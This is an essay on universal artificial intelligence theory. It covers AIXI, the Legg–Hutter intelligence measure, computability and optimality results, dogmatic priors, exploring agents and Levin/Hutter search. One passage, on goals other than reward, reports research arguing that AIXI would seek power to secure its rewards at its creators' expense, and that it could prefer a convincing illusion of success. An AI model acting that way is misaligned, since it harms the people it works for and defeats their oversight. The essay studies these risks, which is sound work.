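Trying B is more worthwhile when the agent has a longer life. With n pulls left, it is better than always pulling A whenever B's good world has a weight above 1/(n + 1). This threshold is 0.01 for 99 pulls but one third for two, so an agent with two pulls that gave the good world a weight of 0.3 would pull A twice and never find out whether B was better. Whether AIXI explores therefore depends on its prior weights and the length of its life.

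Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, describes the choice of m as the only significant arbitrariness in the model. The usual way to avoid a fixed lifetime is to multiply each reward by a factor that shrinks geometrically with time, but this also introduces a horizon. If the factor is multiplied by 0.95 each cycle, the agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead. Hutter found discounts under which the horizon grows with the agent's age more appealing, since people aged k seldom plan for more than the next k years. One argument against looking too far ahead is that a young agent with a distant horizon relies on predictions it has little reason to trust, since the proof that ξ predicts well applies when the agent's experience is long compared with its horizon.

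### What Hutter added to Solomonoff and Bellman

Bellman's theory covers agents that act, but it requires them to know μ. Solomonoff's theory allows μ to be unknown, but only for predictors that don't influence the data. Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) presents AIXI as the union of the two, though joining them required some changes to both.

To adapt Solomonoff induction to an agent, Hutter had the hypotheses take actions as inputs. ξ assigns probabilities to observations and rewards, and treats actions as given. The proof of convergence carries over with little change, so ξ's predictions approach the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs. This doesn't guarantee good predictions about actions the agent never tries, which is one reason optimality is much harder to prove for AIXI than for Solomonoff induction. Even when its rewards are for correct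 predictions, AIXI doesn't reduce exactly to Solomonoff's predictor, and Hutter could prove only weak error bounds for it.

Hutter changes Bellman's framework by using the complete history as the state. Most reinforcement learning algorithms make the Markov assumption, that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. This is nearly true of a chess position but not of a single frame from a video camera. Using the complete history makes the assumption unnecessary, but it also means that no state ever occurs twice, so the agent can't learn by averaging over repeated visits. Hutter imagines an agent that lives for about 2^32 cycles and has some 2^65536 possible inputs, so it will never see most of them. AIXI can generalize in such a world only because short programs make predictions about histories that have never occurred.

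Hutter also separated how fast an agent learns from how much computation it uses. In his sense, an agent is universally optimal if no other program can learn significantly faster, measured in cycles of interaction rather than running time. He reasoned that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not by itself enable a machine to drive a car, because nobody has stated exactly what problem the machine must solve. AIXI was meant to supply that statement. The separation makes a general theory possible, but a theory that ignores running time cannot show that any physical machine could learn as fast as AIXI.

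The main idea has changed little since Hutter's first report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000). The report used the word "credit" for what later papers call reward, and it already contained the time-bounded variant that became AIXI*tl*. By December, Hutter was at IDSIA, a research institute in Switzerland, and had written a shorter version. Hutter's 2005 book devoted 300 pages to the theory. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) is a 500-page textbook for late undergraduates, with algorithms for readers to implement. Google DeepMind's page on the textbook calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

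### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

A gold standard requires a scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where V is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The cap on total reward removes the need for a discount factor, because each environment has its own way of spreading rewards over time.

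The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does the chess computer Deep Blue, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. An agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation does better than both. It still fails in an environment that gives reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, but an agent that remembers its last two steps can handle this. Both of these agents do badly on a playground slide, where climbing brings no reward, resting at the bottom brings a little, and sliding down brings sixteen times as much as resting in the same cycle. An agent must look two rewards ahead to do well there. Legg and Hutter don't claim to know where people would rank, since much of the human brain is specialized for input from human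 senses.

The lever example shows why AIXI has the highest possible score. If we ignore the cap on rewards and let E contain only the two lever worlds, with weights 0.4 and 0.6, the policy "always pull A" earns 1.0 in both worlds, so it scores 1.0. The policy "try B, then keep whichever lever is better" earns 2 in one world and 0.5 in the other, so it scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. These are the same sums as before. In general, averaging a policy's rewards over environments with weights 2^−K gives its expected reward under the mixture, and AIXI is by definition the policy that maximizes this expected reward.

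The result is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match the equations for AIXI. The case for AIXI as the most intelligent agent depends on whether the measure is good, and especially on its weights.

Legg and Hutter defend the weights with Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that a good measure should reward this preference for simple rules on average, even if it leads to failure in some environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to define it. The number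 series is weak support for the weights because it shows only that people who set intelligence tests prefer simple rules. It does not show that simple environments should count for exponentially more than complex ones, or that program length is the right kind of simplicity. The weights also depend on the universal machine, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple machines.

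Some definitions of intelligence include the efficient use of limited resources, but Legg and Hutter deliberately leave it out. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. An agent does score higher on their measure if it learns from less data, as one would expect from Hutter's definition of optimality.

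The measure depends on K, which no program can compute. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a program can compute the measure only asymptotically, which makes it hard to turn into a test. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing an agent in a large random sample of environments. They considered the gap between definition and test normal and compared it to randomness, which also has an exact definition that no finite set of tests can fully check.

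### How far AIXI is from being computable

No program can compute AIXI's actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction. Suppose some program did compute them. Then one could write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent, giving a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts and 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture. By assumption, AIXI always does what the program predicts, so it keeps receiving 0 and learns to expect this. Its expected reward eventually falls below w, on a scale where the best possible future counts as 1. But deviating would have an expected reward of at least w, because this environment would then give a reward of 1 in every later cycle. AIXI maximizes expected reward, so it would deviate, which contradicts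 the assumption. Putnam's argument against computable predictors uses the same technique.

Logicians rank uncomputable functions by difficulty in the arithmetical hierarchy. Its lowest level, Δ₁, contains the functions that a program can compute. Functions at the next level, Δ₂, are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of answers that converges to the correct one but cannot determine how close it has come. Solomonoff's predictions are at this level. Approximating functions at Δ₃ in this way requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Δ₄ requires a stronger oracle.

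Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, or it would be useless as a guide for practical research. They prove the following upper bounds. Here "near-best" means within some fixed small distance of the highest expected reward.

| Agent | Best policy | Near-best policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ, known computable environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
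| AIXI, infinite horizon, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, revised definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

The columns differ because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, a program that approximates both values might find one slightly ahead, then the other, and change its recommendation forever. An agent that only needs a near-best action can ignore such small differences.

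AIXI's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever, although some programs in the mixture stop producing output. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The formula assigns the first action a value of zero, so the agent chooses the second. In this sense the original AIXI did not maximize expected reward. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward received before the end, which corrects the choice and lowers the agent by one level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

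These results correct Hutter's 2012 claim that AIXI's actions were limit-computable. For the original infinite-horizon agent, Leike and Hutter constructed universal machines on which even a near-best policy is not limit-computable. For a finite lifetime, their upper bound for the exact agent is one level above limit-computable, and only the near-best version is certain to be limit-computable. Even that is a low standard, because a program can approach the right action without ever showing how much longer it needs to run. As the first row of the table shows, a program can find a near-best policy for an agent that knows its environment, if that environment is computable. A program cannot do the same for AIXI because AIXI does not know its environment.

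### Goals other than reward

AIXI's only goal is to receive reward. Legg and Hutter chose this goal because they couldn't assume that an agent would understand language. People likewise train dogs with treats instead of explanations, and can use the same treats to teach many different tricks. Hutter noted that the humans who provide the reward would then "dictate what is good and what is wrong".

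The drawback is that AIXI maximizes the reward signal itself, whatever its designers meant by it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say that AIXI would arguably seek power to secure its rewards, even at its creators' expense, and that no choice of rewards would prevent this. Researchers had already proposed some alternatives, such as Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which seek out observations that surprise them. Wyeth and Hutter generalize AIXI to a wide class of goals by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected u under the mixture.

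Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at time t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring u to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. They prove that a best policy then always exists.

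Programs that stop producing output are a problem here too, because a utility function for infinite histories doesn't assign a value to a history that breaks off. The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of death, so the designer has to assign a utility to each history that ends early. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could just as naturally represent ignorance about what happens next, since the hypothesis has stopped making predictions. Under this interpretation, their formula assumes the worst continuation.

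The two readings can lead to different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the environment has a 1/2 chance of stopping before giving it. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per cycle, because that is the smallest reward in this environment. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so action 2 is better. When the smallest possible reward is zero, the two readings agree, and both give the same value as the revised definition of AIXI.

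Reading the gap as ignorance also has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate u from below, it can do the same for the agent's expected utility, which isn't generally true on the other reading. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they call their analysis exploratory. Their generalization also leaves the hardest part to the designer, who has to write a utility function that expresses what people want. That function must be defined in terms of the agent's own actions and observations, so an agent with the new kind of goal could still prefer a convincing illusion of success to real success.

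## What "optimal" means for a universal agent

No agent can do best in every environment. Suppose an agent's first press of one of two buttons determines all its later rewards. In one world, the left button brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the right button brings 0 forever. In a second world, the buttons are swapped. Whichever button the agent presses first, it does as badly as possible in one of the two worlds. Calling an agent optimal in unknown environments therefore requires a weaker definition of "optimal", and researchers have proposed several.

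Hutter's 2005 book predicted that AIXI would turn out to be universally optimal. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine (UTM).

Rewards here lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has value 1. Researchers call a reward of 1 forever heaven and a reward of 0 forever hell.

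### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. AIXI by definition has the highest weighted average across the environments in the mixture, and every environment has a positive weight. A policy that did better than AIXI in some environment and worse in none would therefore have a higher average than AIXI, which is impossible.

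Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always takes the same action. To improve on a policy π, a rival policy must act differently from π after some history. A "buddy environment" reproduces exactly that history, then gives the agent maximum reward forever if it takes π's next action and minimum reward forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so it is not at least as good as π in every environment. The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. Such an environment exists for every policy and every rival, so Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal, though true, doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

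### Optimality on a weighted average

Balanced Pareto optimality compares policies by their average value over all environments, weighted by a prior. With the universal prior, this average is the Legg–Hutter score. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the precise sense that it maximizes this score. But the prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, so which policy scores highest also depends on that choice.

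It is easy to choose a UTM that gives AIXI a low score. One can define an environment in which the first action that AIXI chooses on some standard machine leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. If the new UTM gives this environment a weight of 0.99, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

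Even on a fixed machine, a program can score almost as well as AIXI without being able to learn. If each cycle's reward counts 0.95 times as much as the previous one's, the first 90 cycles carry 99% of the total weight. A program that stored a table of AIXI's actions in those cycles, for every possible history, would score within 0.01 of AIXI. The table would be impossibly large, but Leike and Hutter use the idea to prove that computable policies can get arbitrarily close to the highest score and to the lowest.

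### Priors that disable the agent

A bad choice of machine can also ruin AIXI's own behaviour. For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m cycles, Leike and Hutter constructed a UTM whose programs all begin with a mask of m bits. The machine swaps the two actions in every cycle where the mask has a 1, and runs the rest of the program on an ordinary UTM. All masks have equal weight, so for every program that rewards action 0 in some cycle, an equally likely one rewards action 1. Under this "indifference prior", all policies therefore have the same expected reward, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties.

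This machine is rather artificial. It has no programs shorter than m bits, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. A Solomonoff predictor would have a similar problem on such a machine, because it would have no useful guarantee for the first m symbols.

The "dogmatic prior" is more damaging. Choose any computable policy π as the dogma, and any universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but sends the agent to hell the first time it does anything else. Then combine the two:

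$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps some positive weight.

With ε = 0.1, the two parts have weights of 0.5 and 0.05, or about 0.91 and 0.09 after rescaling. These proportions stay the same for as long as the agent obeys, because ν and ξ then give every observation the same probability. If the agent disobeys, it expects hell with probability 0.91. Even if the rest of the mixture promised heaven, disobeying would be worth only

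$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{11}\times 1 \approx 0.09$$

The value of obeying is the value of π under ξ. As long as this value is more than 0.1, AIXI obeys and so never learns that the threat is empty. It may deviate from π only if it expects almost no reward from following it, since it then has little to lose.

Suppose the dogma is "always pull lever A", and A gives a reward of 0.5 each time. In the earlier example with two levers, a long enough life made it worth trying lever B, because a failed trial wasted only one pull. Here the agent believes that trying B will probably lose it all future reward. A longer life increases this supposed loss along with the possible gain, so it doesn't make trying B worthwhile.

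A small enough ε makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well or as badly as any chosen computable policy in every environment. Some versions of AIXI therefore score close to the minimum on a standard machine. Conversely, on a suitable machine, the policy of doing nothing scores within any chosen margin of the maximum.

### Why a bad machine costs a predictor so little

The dogmatic machine is close to an ordinary one in the usual sense. For ε = 0.1, Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the original UTM need at most 4 extra bits to run on it. A change of machine with this overhead would add at most 4 bits to a Solomonoff predictor's total log loss over an infinite sequence, but it can make AIXI follow an arbitrary rule for its entire lifetime.

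A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a hypothesis that keeps predicting badly keeps losing weight. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a false belief about an action it doesn't take. AIXI therefore can't have an invariance theorem like the one for Kolmogorov complexity.

The problem can arise even when the task is prediction. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. This policy is worth about 1/3, well above 0.1, so AIXI follows it and predicts worse than a coin toss. But if the agent cares only about its next reward, the prospect of hell afterward doesn't affect its choice, and AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction.

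### What AIXI still learns

AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own actions, and with probability 1 its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. Even a dogmatic AIXI learns quite accurately how much reward it gets by following its dogma. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* emphasizes that this kind of convergence does not require a stationary environment, so the world may keep changing, for example because it contains other learning agents.

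Hutter also proved a stronger result for narrower classes of environments. A policy is self-optimizing for a class if its value converges to the best possible value in every environment in the class. He showed that if such a policy exists, then the Bayesian agent, which maximizes expected reward under a mixture over the class, is also self-optimizing.

According to Leike's 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the theorem has caused much confusion because Hutter did not state explicitly which histories it covered. The theorem requires the other policies to be near-optimal on the same history as the Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent given the records of a thorough explorer learns enough to act optimally from then on, but it may never collect such records on its own.

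The theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, which has no self-optimizing policies. If an agent hasn't tried an action for a long time, it can't tell from the history whether the action has become valuable, so no policy can be near-optimal in every environment that fits the history.

The theorem does apply to ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. Exploring such an environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps. If that number is 1,000 and the agent plans 100,000 steps ahead, starting from scratch loses about 1% of the value, and this share shrinks as the horizon grows. Hutter's result therefore requires a growing horizon. With a fixed one, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these environments. The agent's mixture must also contain only ergodic processes, so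 the result applies to a more specialized agent than AIXI.

### Asymptotic optimality

An agent that need not be good at first, only eventually, has an easier standard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions. Let V* be the best value that any policy could achieve from the current history onward, and let V^π be the agent's own value. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

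$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1 as t grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all cycles so far goes to zero. The weak version allows an agent to go on making costly experiments forever, provided they become rare enough.

Neither version involves a prior, so neither depends on the UTM. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not.

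The proof starts with a world μ in which a safe action pays 1/2 per cycle. An exploratory action begins a stretch of zero rewards so long that later rewards hardly count. Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in this world. Each time, the true value of its behaviour would be close to zero, and since AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, it would come to expect this. But μ has some fixed weight w in the mixture, so AIXI could always expect at least w/2 by playing safe. An agent that maximizes expected reward would not give up w/2 for almost nothing, so AIXI must stop exploring at some point. Now consider another world that is identical up to that point, after which exploring leads to the maximum reward. AIXI no longer explores, so it never discovers the difference, and its value stays 1/2 below the best possible value forever. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

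The decision to stop can be sensible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives no reward until some unknown time, after which it always gives a reward of 1. The agent believes with probability 1/2 that this time will never come, and with probability 1/4 that it has already come at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that it will never give one rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries action 1 again.

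Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal, even in the weak sense, in all deterministic computable environments. Their negative result on strong asymptotic optimality, which Leike and Hutter cited in 2015 as showing it to be impossible, holds only for agents that never act at random. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring, and whenever a deterministic agent explores, its value may fall well below the best. A randomizing agent can instead explore with a probability that shrinks toward zero, so it loses little value at any given moment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter used this approach in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) to build Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded.

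The horizon matters for weak optimality too. An agent must sometimes explore for as long as it plans ahead, because a reward may lie at the end of a long sequence of actions. Under the human-like discounting that Hutter found appealing, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Each such experiment then takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far, so the average gap can't go to zero, and no deterministic agent can be even weakly asymptotically optimal.

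### Agents that keep exploring

Researchers have repaired AIXI's main weakness by making agents explore more than their expected reward justifies.

| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | When it expects to learn more than a shrinking threshold | Weak asymptotic optimality | Horizon grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling | When it acts on a wrong hypothesis | Expected gap goes to zero | None on the discounting |
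| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Strong asymptotic optimality | Bounded horizon |
| AIQI | At random, at a constant rate | Gap eventually at most ε | Its class of predictors contains the true one |

Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp agent normally behaves like AIXI, but it has bursts of exploration in which it tries to learn as much as possible about which environment it is in. Under a suitable prior there is only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts become rarer.

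An agent using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, and acts as if that environment were the real one. After about one horizon, it picks again. The true environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps picking it occasionally and gains experience with the best policy. If the rewards are lower than expected in the environment it picked, the agent lowers that environment's probability.

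The extra exploration can greatly reduce an agent's reward even where nothing dangerous can happen. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with one lever that gives a reward slightly below 1 and n others, one of which gives 1 while the rest give nothing. If the first lever gives 0.99, there are 100 others, and the agent has 100 pulls, a Bayesian agent stays with the first lever and gets a total reward 1 lower than the best policy would. An agent using Thompson sampling searches for the perfect lever and gets about 50 less than the best policy.

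Another approach is to make the agent optimistic. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves the claim in its title only for finite or compact classes of environments, so the proof doesn't cover all computable environments.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces the newest of these agents, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of the environment. Before each choice, a Bayesian mixture of predictors uses the full history and the reward totals that followed earlier actions to estimate how much reward would follow each action over the next H cycles. AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. It doesn't plan ahead, but as its estimates become accurate, it keeps choosing the best action given its own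 later behaviour, which improves in the same way.

Kim and Lee proved that for any chosen ε > 0, suitable settings ensure that

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\; V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \le \varepsilon$$

with probability 1. For a discount factor of 0.95 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow a random action in at most one cycle in 2,000. The agent must look 149 cycles ahead, round its reward totals to steps no larger than 1/2,000, and insert these totals into its history at intervals of at least 226 cycles. The gap doesn't go to zero, because the random actions never stop.

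The guarantee sets no time limit. With two actions and the settings above, the proof requires a measure of the agent's prediction error to fall below 10^−280 before the bound takes effect. The guarantee also requires AIQI's class of predictors to include one that is correct about AIQI's own future rewards. This condition is circular because those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictors. A known construction satisfies it using a device called a reflective oracle.

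AIQI doesn't share all of AIXI's strengths. If a self-optimizing policy exists for histories that another agent produced, AIXI can learn from those histories to act optimally. AIQI may instead learn how well each action worked out for the other agent, which may differ from how well it would work out for AIQI.

### The price of exploring everything

V* is the highest value the agent can achieve from its current situation. If an agent has fallen into a trap where every action gives reward 0 forever, every policy is optimal, including the one it follows. Asymptotic optimality therefore gives an agent no reason to avoid traps.

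Strong asymptotic optimality even drives agents into traps, as Cohen and colleagues proved. They assume that the real environment has no heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has tried some risky sequence of actions only finitely many times, though the opportunity keeps recurring. Then some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen so far, but one more try there leads to heaven. The agent has to be near-optimal in that environment too, so it must try again. By this argument, it tries every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunities recur. If one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 1 in 23,000.

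With probability 1, then, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to do so, a condition Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents. AIQI's random actions have the same effect, since any short sequence of actions will eventually occur by chance. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly. It seemed unlikely, but the only way to be sure was a dangerous experiment.

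In this light, AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal is partly a strength. The agent may stop exploring because it decides that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. Whether it stops at a sensible time depends on its prior.

One way around this problem is to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the average reward per cycle that Thompson sampling loses, compared with following the best policy from the start, goes to zero under two conditions. The discounting must be suitable, and the reward lost in recovering from mistakes must become small enough over time. This guarantee is much more meaningful, but it excludes the dangerous environments.

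Another solution is to have a mentor explore for the agent. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which sometimes hands control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. This guarantee requires a bounded horizon and a prior that includes the mentor's policy. Mentee's safety depends on a mentor who can be trusted not to do anything disastrous.

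### Is there a natural machine?

If some UTM were the natural choice, AIXI's optimality under that machine's prior would mean more. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify such a machine by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter simulators more likely, and looking for a stable long-run distribution over machines. He found that no such distribution exists.

One way to restrict the choice of machine is to require that it and some ordinary reference machine can simulate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the choice to the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that the requirement could admit some dogmatic priors. It would exclude the indifference prior for an agent with a long life, because the simulator they give in one direction takes m bits. But for the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, that simulator takes only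 4 bits. In the other direction, the length depends mainly on the reference machine and the dogma's complexity, so a simple dogma such as "do nothing" adds very little. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for very capable agents, but these figures give some reason to doubt that simplicity alone is enough.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but that it may still serve as a gold standard. Bayesian decision theory is also relative, since it doesn't supply a prior, but people find it useful because it determines what follows from one. Similarly, AIXI defines exactly one way to act for each UTM, apart from ties. The results on what it learns and how far it is from being computable don't depend on knowing which UTM is right.

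I think this defence succeeds, but accepting it means giving up a good deal. With Solomonoff induction, people who choose different machines will eventually agree about the predictions if the data come from a computable source. With AIXI, they may disagree forever about what to do, and comparing their agents' intelligence requires yet another choice of machine. The guarantees that avoid this problem apply to other agents and don't cover any finite stretch of time. Leike's thesis ends its discussion of optimality by returning to its original question of what a good criterion would be.

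## Proof search as a way of choosing programs

Neither Solomonoff's predictor nor AIXI proves theorems, and no computer can run either of them. Deduction becomes useful when running time matters. A computer solving a problem could run any of infinitely many programs, so it must choose which ones to spend time on. It can try programs and check their answers, or it can search for proofs about them.

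### Levin search

In 1973, Levin published a search method for problems whose answers are easy to check. Sheffield (2023) uses factoring as an example in *the best algorithm ever*. Nobody knows a fast way to find the prime factors of a large number, but a computer can quickly multiply the proposed factors and test whether each is prime. In general, the task is to find some y for which g(y) = x, given a target x and a function g that can be computed quickly.

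Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program p of length ℓ(p) a share 2^−ℓ(p) of the computing time. It checks each answer the programs produce and stops at the first correct one. If p alone would take t steps to produce a correct answer and check it, the whole search takes at most about 2^ℓ(p) · t steps.

Chedid's *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version that runs one program at a time, in rounds with budgets of T = 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. Each round runs every program of length ℓ up to log₂ T for T · 2^−ℓ steps. The programs are self-delimiting, so these shares add up to at most T. Program p succeeds no later than the first round where its share reaches t, when T is less than 2 · 2^ℓ(p) · t. The rounds up to and including that one take less than 2T steps together, so the total is below 4 · 2^ℓ(p) · t. Chedid's figure is half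 as large because it assumes the last budget fits the program exactly.

The factor 2^ℓ(p) doesn't depend on x, so as the numbers to be factored get longer, Levin search's running time grows no faster than the best factoring program's, even though nobody knows which program that is. But the factor is enormous. If the best program has 100 bits and takes a million steps, the search may take 10^36 steps, or about 40 billion years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second.

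A more elaborate schedule doesn't help much. A simple one gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. Two experts had suggested that this simple schedule does worse than a more elaborate one when the successful program is far down the list. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, pointed out that the elaborate schedule is itself a program on the list, so the simple schedule runs it too and is slower by at most a constant factor.

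Levin's rule is more practical when the search space is small or the initial weights are good. It amounts to trying candidates in order of running time divided by probability. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies a descendant of the rule, Levin tree search, to chains of reasoning steps that a language model proposes. The search divides the number of steps in each partial solution by the model's probability for that path, and extends the one with the lowest ratio first. Three steps with a probability of 0.5 each have a ratio of 3/0.125 = 24, while five steps with a probability of 0.9 each have a ratio of about 8.5, so the search extends the longer path first.

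Levin search has to check answers because an arbitrary program can print anything, and it has to check them quickly because it may check a great many. This excludes some ordinary problems. Hutter knew of no way to check the product of two matrices with certainty that was faster than multiplying them. Yes-or-no answers can be even harder to check. If a program answers that a logical formula has no solution, the only way to check may be to solve the problem again. An agent's choice of action is also hard to check, because the agent can't tell from its reward whether another action would have brought more.

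### Hutter search

Hutter avoids this by replacing the check on each answer with one proof about the program that covers all inputs. The user supplies a formal specification p\* of the problem, which can be a slow program that solves it or just a definition of the function to be computed. Hutter search then runs three processes at the same time.

Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all the proofs in a fixed formal system and checks whether the last line of each states that some program p gives the same output as p\* on every input and never takes longer than a bound t_p. The bound is itself a program that computes a number of steps from the input. Whenever A finds such a proof, it adds the pair (p, t_p) to a list.

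Process B, which also gets 10% of the computing time, evaluates the bounds on the list for the actual input x and records which program has the lowest bound so far. The best program may depend on the input, since a bound of 2n³, for example, is lower than one of 50n^2.81 until n exceeds 20 million. Because a bound could itself take very long to compute, B evaluates all of them in parallel and gives more time to shorter pairs of program and bound, as Levin search does.

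Process C gets the remaining 80% and runs the program that B currently ranks best, first for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then for 4, and so on. It switches programs whenever B has found a better one. When a program finishes, C prints its output and stops everything.

Hutter's theorem is that for every program p with a proof of this kind,

$$\text{time}(x) \le 5\, t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

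where time with the subscript t_p is the time needed to compute the bound, and d_p and c_p don't depend on x. The multiplier in front of the running time is 5 for every problem, whereas in Levin search it was 2^ℓ(p). The difference arises because Levin search divides its time among all programs until one succeeds, while process C spends its time on a single program.

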